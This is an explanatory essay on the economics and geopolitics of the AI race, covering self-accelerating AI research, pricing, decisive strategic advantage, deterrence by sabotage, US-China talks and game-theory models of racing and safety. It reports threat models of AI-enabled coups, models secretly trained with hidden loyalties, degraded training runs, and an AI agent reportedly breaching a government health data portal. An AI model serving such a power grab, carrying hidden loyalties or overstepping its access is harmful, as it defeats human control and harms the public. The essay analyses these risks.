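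Another of Anthropic's measures, closer to research itself, compares its models' AI research decisions with those of human researchers. In April, its model Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing that goes to coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much OpenAI uses its models, but the benefit may have grown by less.

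Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower, although the programmers thought the tools had made them faster.

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, try to work out whether the process could sustain itself. By a self-sustaining acceleration they mean that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no more people or computing. Better models do more research, the research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better models. The loop sustains itself if

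return to research × research gained per point of capability × points gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research compares growth in training efficiency with growth in research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. Making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds around 6.5 points on Epoch's index. Each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

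They estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If Claude made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4, and 9% is below the threshold. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure may be lower still.

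But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the return on those nine would already be about 15% per point. They call the calibration very rough and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. A loop too weak to sustain itself also helps its owner. At 9% per point the product is a little under 0.6, so each improvement leads to a smaller one, and a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes training more than 2% more efficient instead of 1%.

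A shortage of chips for experiments could slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Without spare chips, even a million automated researchers couldn't test their ideas. Automation would then most help the companies that already own or rent the most computing power, which is bad for start-ups but wouldn't give Anthropic or Google an advantage over the other.

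They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad abilities that most paid work requires. Like Narayanan, they expect faster progress on the narrow ones. If progress accelerated only on narrow abilities, a developer might train its models at a fraction of its rivals' cost and still have no model that could run a legal department. But they warn that under a real acceleration, even small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power.

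### What a seller can charge

Suppose an AI does a piece of work that would cost $100 if a person did it, and uses $5 of computing. What its owner earns depends on where else the customer could go:

| Customer's next-best option | Most the owner can charge | Owner keeps after computing | Customer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who charges $100 | Just under $100 | About $95 | Almost nothing |
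| A rival AI that needs $20 of computing | Just under $20 | About $15 | $80 |
| An equally good rival AI | About $5 | Almost nothing | $95 |

In the last row, the two sellers can keep undercutting each other to win the customer until the price is close to $5. The AI is as useful as before, and the person has still lost the work, but the customer now gets nearly all the benefit.

If intellectual work is worth $40 trillion a year, a sole seller of AI would keep about $38 trillion of it. A seller whose AI was cheaper than its rivals' would keep about $6 trillion. If rival sellers were equally matched, customers would spend about $2 trillion in total, most of it on chips and electricity. Actual spending would be higher, because customers would buy more work at such low prices. Still, an estimate of the market based on today's salaries assumes today's prices, and competition between AI companies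 would drive those prices far down.

Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Developers can still charge far more for the newest models, but each ability becomes cheap soon after it appears. In 2026 OpenAI cut some prices to compete with lower-cost alternatives, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). Brunicki expects companies to adopt specialised models built on cheap open-source systems, which would reduce Anthropic's market share.

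Customers seem to be getting most of the benefit so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The total was well above what companies earn from the chatbots. This is normal for new technology. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. The same share of $40 trillion would be $880 billion a year. No company has ever made that much profit, so a developer could have a very strong reason to race even if it fell far short of owning intellectual labour.

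OpenAI's revenue also looks more like that of a company selling computing than that of one collecting wages that would otherwise go to workers. Friar said that revenue closely followed computing capacity, which grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025. Revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years, although the models had improved. The comparison is crude, since much of the capacity goes to research and to people who use ChatGPT free. Anthropic, the company with the strongest sales, isn't yet earning a monopolist's profits either. Its operating margin was minus 3% in its latest quarter, though it could be investing what would otherwise be profit in a future monopoly.

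But prices can't stay at the cost of computing forever. A developer that charged only $5 for $5 of computing would have nothing left to train its next model. Some companies would run out of money or merge, and the survivors could raise their prices. If chips are scarce, even equal rivals may be unable to serve everyone, and then they have no reason to cut prices to $5. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition between the makers of large language models, but also economies of scale that could leave the market to a few companies.

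Three surviving developers with similar models might charge $30 for the work in the example and share the income, which would be very profitable for all of them. Each would have to pay for its computers. Anthropic rents some of its computing capacity from Alphabet and SpaceX, which own two of its competitors, so part of whatever it earns by replacing workers already goes to its rivals.

### What law and politics would allow

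Many laws make it harder for a developer to capture the money now paid in salaries. Most countries let only licensed people prescribe medicines or represent clients in court, which protects those jobs even if a machine could do them better. European competition law can punish a dominant company for charging unfair prices. American antitrust law generally lets a company that gained its monopoly lawfully charge what it likes, so it gives customers less protection against a developer that became dominant by building the best model.

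Governments can also let the developer earn the money and then tax it. The ILO says that without government action, generative AI "could exert further downward pressure" on workers' pay, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024). If a company collected trillions of dollars that used to be wages, the people who used to earn that money could still vote. Opposition to AI is already costing the industry money. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

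Far fewer people could control the AI systems than receive income from them. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, so thousands of investors will receive part of any profits. But its seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it on ordinary issues. A separate trust limits the founders' power by electing most of the board. A tax could redistribute the income from AI without changing who controls the systems, and a government can collect that tax only while it remains stronger than the company.

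## Would an AI lead give one state or company lasting power?

A company or state with a large enough lead in AI might no longer have to fear anybody's taxes, laws or armies. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, one that would let its holder dominate the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder be able to keep that position indefinitely.

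Bostrom thought a lead would become decisive only if AI improved quickly enough. Competing projects are typically months or a few years apart, so a project whose AI went from human level to far beyond it in a week would finish before the second project had started. If the same progress took thirty years, the second project would have time to catch up, and probably neither would dominate.

### From a lead of months to dominance

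People who think a lead of months could be decisive expect it to grow in stages. The leader would automate AI research and pull further ahead. It would then use its better models to gain military superiority, or to grow so rich that nobody could compete with it. Finally, it would use that strength to stop everyone else from catching up.

The first stage requires AI research to speed up greatly, which Cunningham and colleagues considered possible but did not find in their rough estimates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that even a modest acceleration might keep a country ahead for years. But a finished model is a set of files, and a rival who stole them would gain months of the leader's research at once, though it would still need enough chips to run the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and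 Dung, 2026) cites Helen Toner among those who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example by destroying their power grids with a cyberweapon, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent that retaliation, perhaps by tracking submarines, finding mobile missile launchers and shooting down any remaining missiles.

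The political scientist James Fearon thinks the argument fails between these two levels, because the threatened state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The size of China's arsenal, about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, supports his view. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of them and missile defences stopped 90% of the rest, three would still get through. The attacker would have to be nearly perfect on its first attempt, without being able to rehearse against the real enemy. But it might not need to attack if its rival believed the attack would work.

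New weapons also take a long time to build. American shipyards began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031. Sceptics argue that such delays limit how fast a leader in AI could turn ideas into military power. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses the submarine to argue that delays could instead help the leader, because America might need a decade to correct a weakness that AI found in its nuclear forces. A rival that could exploit the weakness with software would not have to build new weapons first.

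A country could also use AI to dominate through economic growth, without attacking its rivals. If a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce more than half of the total within five years. But a rival six months behind in AI would reach 30% growth half a year later, and from then on its economy would be only about 11% smaller than if it had started at the same time. A lead of months brings economic dominance only if growth keeps accelerating, or if the leader can deny its rivals the chips and methods they need.

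The leader would then have to use its strength to hold its position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the leader could stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force. The United States had a comparable chance as the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Those four years were longer than the leads people now discuss in AI, and America did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a superintelligence, unlike an atomic bomb, would speed up all military research.

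A company would meet an obstacle much earlier, because it operates inside a country with police and an army. A government that felt threatened could seize the company's data centres or cut off their electricity. The company's leaders would have a better chance of gaining lasting power by working through the government or corrupting the systems it relies on.

### Power inside the winning state

A small group could use obedient AI to make itself the permanent government. Everyone else would lose any say in how they live, even if nobody died and no AI malfunctioned. That would be a catastrophe in itself, and it could happen in a democracy that had won the race.

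*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people might use AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, they failed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI systems that did the work of those troops would refuse such an order only if someone had trained them to.

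A head of government could therefore replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. An employee of a developer could secretly train a model to serve her, and the government might later install that model throughout its army. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at strategy and hacking. This last danger grows with the lead over rivals, so the long lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety would make it worse.

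Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable models. The last two measures require openness, but Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy. The danger of a coup is smaller while armies consist mainly of people. Governments will decide when to change that, but one that fears a faster enemy may not wait for good safeguards.

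Citizens could also lose power without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future government funded by AI with today's governments funded by oil. Many oil states don't depend on their citizens' work, and so neglect them. Most governments do depend on it. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If that money came from data centres, and machines could also replace striking workers and reluctant soldiers, a government would have much less reason to give people what they want. Competition between developers wouldn't prevent this, since workers would lose their bargaining power whoever sold the AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could lose power without anyone planning it.

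Norway is an encouraging exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But most Norwegian adults still work, and the government still depends on their labour.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Foreign governments would have even less influence over the winner than its own citizens, so they might act before anyone won. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying for a strategic monopoly would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of its AI. The rivals would therefore disable the project first, and a state that expected this would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claim that the AI superpowers are already in it.

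The sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference. Hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model disappointed its makers, who would have trouble telling sabotage from bad luck. If that failed, a rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Putting the data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and saboteurs could strike during the work.

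Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make clear in advance what they would attack and why, to build large data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections. They expect the standoff to provide time to develop better verification, not to last for decades.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for this sort of sabotage: Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But China could answer with a nuclear strike on an American city, which none of those targets could have done. The cyberattacks on Iran also delayed its programme but did not end it.

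To deter a project, rivals have to detect it. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not what its chips are computing, and a better training method could bring a project close to dominance without any new buildings, so each government would have to act on a guess. Suppose a government considers domination by its rival half as bad as nuclear war, and is sure that an attack would stop the project. If bombing a data centre carries a 10% risk of nuclear war, the government should attack once it puts the chance of domination above 20%. If hidden sabotage carries only a 1% risk, the threshold falls to 2%. Safer sabotage is therefore a more believable threat, but it would also tempt governments to attack projects that were probably harmless.

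Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that those safer forms of sabotage may not remain available. If AI makes data centres very hard to hack or infiltrate, only missiles will be left. In a later paper with Matthew Rendall, they find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over work that looks harmless, particularly while its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They add that a government might still risk nuclear war, as America did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The threat may therefore become believable only after the fairly safe kinds of sabotage are no longer available, when the remaining options are very dangerous.

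### War by mistake

Rendall and colleagues think a race would expose the United States to three risks: losing it, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. A war could start even if nobody decided on sabotage. Governments in a hurry may let AI make more military decisions, which leaves people less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles and its abilities are hard to measure, so two governments could each believe they would win. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would add to the tension over a place the superpowers might already fight over.

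An accident could also look like an attack. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If an American company's agent breached a Chinese hospital's systems while the two governments were threatening each other's data centres, Chinese officials would have to guess whether the US government had ordered it.

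The two governments have begun to prepare for such cases. Their first attempt, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Still, that November the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, and in May Trump and Xi agreed to start a regular dialogue. In September Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents, in talks that left out chip controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

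On 25 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". By 10 November Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

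The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced friendly words and few details. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding that people should always take part in military decisions appears in no written statement from the summit. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check the other's compliance.

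The incident channel could be useful sooner. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. That would take less work than a treaty, and the channel would reduce the risk of war even if neither country slowed down.

American officials also say they don't want to dominate China. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", although it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The two militaries held talks on crisis communication in November, according to the Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But China can't be sure that an America with a decisive advantage would keep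 Colby's promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* looks for ways to make such promises more believable, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for a model's behaviour.

### Whether a slowdown hands China the lead

The United States and China have announced no limits on how fast they develop AI, so for now an American slowdown would be one-sided. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that the institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

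Whether it is right depends on how far behind China is. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Other measures make the gap look smaller. On a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index. These comparisons leave out models that developers have not released, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

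If the United States leads by seven months and China keeps its present pace, a complete American pause would erase the lead in seven months, and American development at half speed would erase it in fourteen. The AI Futures Project expects Amodei's proposed waiting period to delay automated AI research by about two months, which would erase less than a third of the lead. The institute's warning is therefore reasonable for a long one-sided moratorium but exaggerated for a short delay. Even after a long moratorium, China would have to catch up first, and to pull ahead it would then have to make discoveries that it could no longer copy from American companies.

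It would also have to make them with fewer good chips. The best American chip that China is allowed to buy is Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's most advanced. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. He thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", as Reuters reported, though he has an interest in saying that American controls work. A government determined to reach AGI as soon as possible would probably want every H200 it could get. Beijing seems to be accepting less computing power now to avoid depending on American suppliers later.

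Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, a practice the United States moved to restrict on 16 November. If the new rule works, it will give the United States more room to delay. But it has also annoyed the Chinese government, whose cooperation a longer slowdown would require. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

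A lead of a few months could give a developer time for a useful amount of safety work. A developer might use 5% of its computing power for safety research and 95% to make its models more capable. If it switched to an even split for six months, it would do as much safety computing as it would otherwise do in five years. If capability progress is proportional to the computing used for it, the developer would fall a little under three months behind its old schedule, which a seven-month lead would cover.

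The developer could use that time to test a model thoroughly, trace a known fault and retrain the model to remove it. It might not be able to answer an open scientific question, such as how to tell whether a model much cleverer than its examiners is deceiving them. Research depends on more than computing power, and ten times as much computing power doesn't produce ten times as many good ideas.

### Two mistaken races

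Estimates of a rival's progress have been badly wrong before. In 1939 physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and they had good reason, since chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission. But by mid-1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept only a small research programme. The Americans didn't know this, and that same year they began the Manhattan Project to build their own bomb.

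In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made towards an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan.

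AI companies could also carry on if the fear of China proved mistaken, because they would still have to repay investors and compete with one another. The comparison with Germany is weaker evidence that Chinese competition is imaginary, because Germany's work was secret and had stalled, while Chinese developers publish models that anyone can test.

The missile gap is a closer parallel to a mistake about who is ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that it might have 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to reduce the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the Soviets had four, and that America was well ahead.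 Kennedy still expanded the American missile force, and the Soviet Union probably sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because it was behind.

Photographs corrected the false belief in a missile gap because missile launchers are large and stay in place. Nobody can photograph a training method, so a false belief about a secret Chinese project might last much longer. Politicians and companies that benefit from the belief would have little reason to question it, just as the air force and its suppliers had little reason to question the missile gap.

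But governments can also underestimate a rival. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for such a test.

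## Does rivalry make developers accept more risk?

A developer that believes a rival is close behind, rightly or wrongly, has a reason to cut its safety work. Researchers have used game theory to work out how much it would cut. In the simplest models, each competitor makes one main choice, such as how careful to be or when to release a finished system. These models can show what would make the race more or less dangerous, but not how dangerous the real race is, because none of their numbers come from measurements.

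### A rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which depends on factors such as talent, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of disaster.

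Every team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's safe victory depends on its enmity, e, which measures how much it minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0. At an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If e is 0.5, it values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the best team leads the second-best by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if

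s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can stay ahead as long as its safety is no higher than Δ/e, and it has no reason to go lower, so

leader's safety = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it. Accepting defeat is worth the same (0.5 × 0.4), so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, the second team gets nothing from accepting defeat and will take any chance of winning. The leader then has to cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

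The second team's enmity sets this limit, so even a leader that didn't mind losing would have to cut its safety just as far to stay ahead.

A company that loses to another company may go bankrupt, but its staff will survive, so its enmity should be well below 1. A government that expects permanent domination by a foreign enemy might have an enmity close to 1. By this reasoning, a lead over a foreign enemy adds less safety than the same lead over a commercial rival.

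The size of the leads is harder to estimate. The typical top model on Epoch AI's index has stayed at the top for about seven weeks, but Δ measures a lead in safety precautions rather than time. A Δ of 0.2 means that the leader could take a fifth of the precautions needed for complete safety and still tie with a rival that took none. We can't convert seven weeks into a value of Δ because nobody knows how long it takes to make a powerful AI completely safe.

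### More teams and better information

More teams usually mean more danger, because the second-best of many teams is likely to be close behind the best. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
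|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability, including its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are may already be ahead, in which case cutting safety would only add danger. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, even a very capable leader takes risks if the second team is close.

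These results have exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everything is public. More teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of a large group.

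Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that revealing capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. The leader can be more careful if states learn that they are far apart, but if they learn that they are close, any precaution might lose them the race. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

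AI developers know a good deal about one another, because they publish test scores and sell models that anyone can try. They know less about the models their rivals keep private. By Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning, secrecy might sometimes make the race a little safer, but they also warn that it gets in the way of the trust rivals would need to reach an agreement.

### Promising to share the prize

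Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce enmity, including shared discoveries and joint projects. If OpenAI kept its promise to assist a rival that comes close to AGI first, that would be an extreme example, since it would turn two teams into one.

Another way is a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Developers would promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits they made from AI. The clause was meant to spread the benefits of AI fairly. Bova, Müller and Harack added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) and found that it could also make the race safer.

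Suppose that every team in the race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 promises to give half its profits to good causes, and values a dollar given to those causes at 60% of a dollar it keeps. Winning safely is now worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Losing to a safe winner is worth 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55, because the loser also values the winner's donations. Losing therefore leaves a team 0.25 worse off than winning, a drop of 31.25%, compared with 50% before the promise. The leader can raise its safety to 0.2 ÷ 0.3125 = 0.64, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 36%.

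In general, if teams give away a share τ of the prize, and d measures how bad they think the donations are on the same scale as enmity, enmity falls to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

In the example, d is 0.4. If the teams promised to give away about 71% of the prize, the leader could be completely safe and would also be better off, with a certain prize worth about 0.71 instead of a 40% chance of a prize worth 1.

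Bova and colleagues find that firms have the most to gain from such a promise when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that it should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up profits alone. They also find that developers rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead, and take this as evidence that the promise is credible.

But that only applies to developers who are still racing. A developer that has already built AGI safely gains nothing more from the promise and would rather keep the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A windfall clause is also less useful to governments that fear military defeat, because donations to good causes would not protect them from the winner's weapons.

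### When the danger outweighs the advantage

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can choose any level of safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that can each choose only a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. In this model, exactly one country develops AGI and receives an amount A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B.

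If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control. When the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating therefore pays only if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If this is true, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint is also an equilibrium and both would prefer it.

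Under Abraham and colleagues' formula, restraint can be stable even when the danger is smaller than the first-mover advantage, although they summarise the condition as a comparison between the two. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, but accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by only 25 percentage points, so its expected gain is 20. Any shared cost above 20 makes restraint stable. Since x can't be less than zero, a shared cost of half the first-mover advantage is always enough.

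In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race to build it would be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control and would undermine liberal democracy. They call this a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better strategy for both sides. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), at RAND, also finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when the analysis includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

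Money earned before AGI arrives can make restraint harder. In another version of Abraham and colleagues' model, each country keeps to one pace and earns something every round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns 2 more per round than it would if both were careful. Restraint would then require a shared cost above 38, up from 20. Restraint would become easier if customers paid more for careful work.

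Even a very large shared loss, c, does not guarantee restraint. In the first version, a country whose rival accelerates gets 40 − c if it keeps to the baseline and 60 − c if it accelerates too. Accelerating leaves it 20 better off however large c is, because its rival has already exposed both countries to the danger.

This depends on the assumption that a second country's acceleration adds no further danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If the second acceleration added more than 20 units of harm, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

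### Dividing the industry among more companies

Companies, unlike the superpowers, can merge or multiply, and governments have some influence over how many there are. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

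A company with no rivals gains only time by moving faster, while one of five equal companies can also take the prize from the other four. In the earlier example of five developers with a 3% risk each, the danger grew because there were more models that might go wrong. Rivalry adds to that danger by making each company less careful than it would be on its own.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school. Firms that stay out of the race still suffer if another firm causes a catastrophe, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

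The critical size also determines how limits on computing power affect risk. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above the critical size, it also makes a catastrophe more likely, but below it, firms put enough of the extra resources into safety to make a catastrophe less likely. Restricting chips could therefore make a market with few developers more dangerous. Nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety work removes, so it is hard to say whether the five leading American companies are above or below the critical size.

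Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. This could reduce the risk of an accident, but it would give the remaining companies more power, which defenders of competition consider the greater danger. She and her co-authors also see merit in a cautious public AI project that would encourage private developers to slow down.

A single company could have a similar effect by convincingly committing to move more slowly, because its rivals would feel less pressure. This gives some support to Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top", since rivals may become more careful even if they don't copy its practices. But Anthropic loosened its safety policy in 2026, so rivals have reason to doubt any promise it makes to hold back.

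UChicago Harris also quotes Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who thinks companies may be asking for regulation because common rules would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### A loss that both sides suffer

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not make a developer more careful, as long as the catastrophe would hit its rival equally hard.

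In his model, two competitors each decide when to deploy AGI. Deploying costs I and has a probability π of producing safe AGI worth V. The follower receives a share S of that value and the leader keeps the rest. If the AGI is misaligned, both sides lose D. Their payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A competitor wants to deploy first if the leader's payoff is higher. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines and cancels. If the winner takes everything, S is zero, and the competitor deploys as soon as πV exceeds I, however large D is.

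Suppose π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 100. Competitors will rush to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, but the leader expects to gain only if it is worth more than 37.5. If AGI is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10 but deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 20 as the follower. If D rises to 1,000, the leader expects to lose 190 and the follower 200. The difference is still 10, so the leader still deploys.

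Tan calls the values between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". His two thresholds imply that when the winner takes everything, this region exists whenever deployment carries any risk of catastrophe. That is simpler than the condition he prints, which does not follow from the thresholds. A larger D widens the region because AGI must be worth more to justify the risk, while the value at which competitors rush stays the same.

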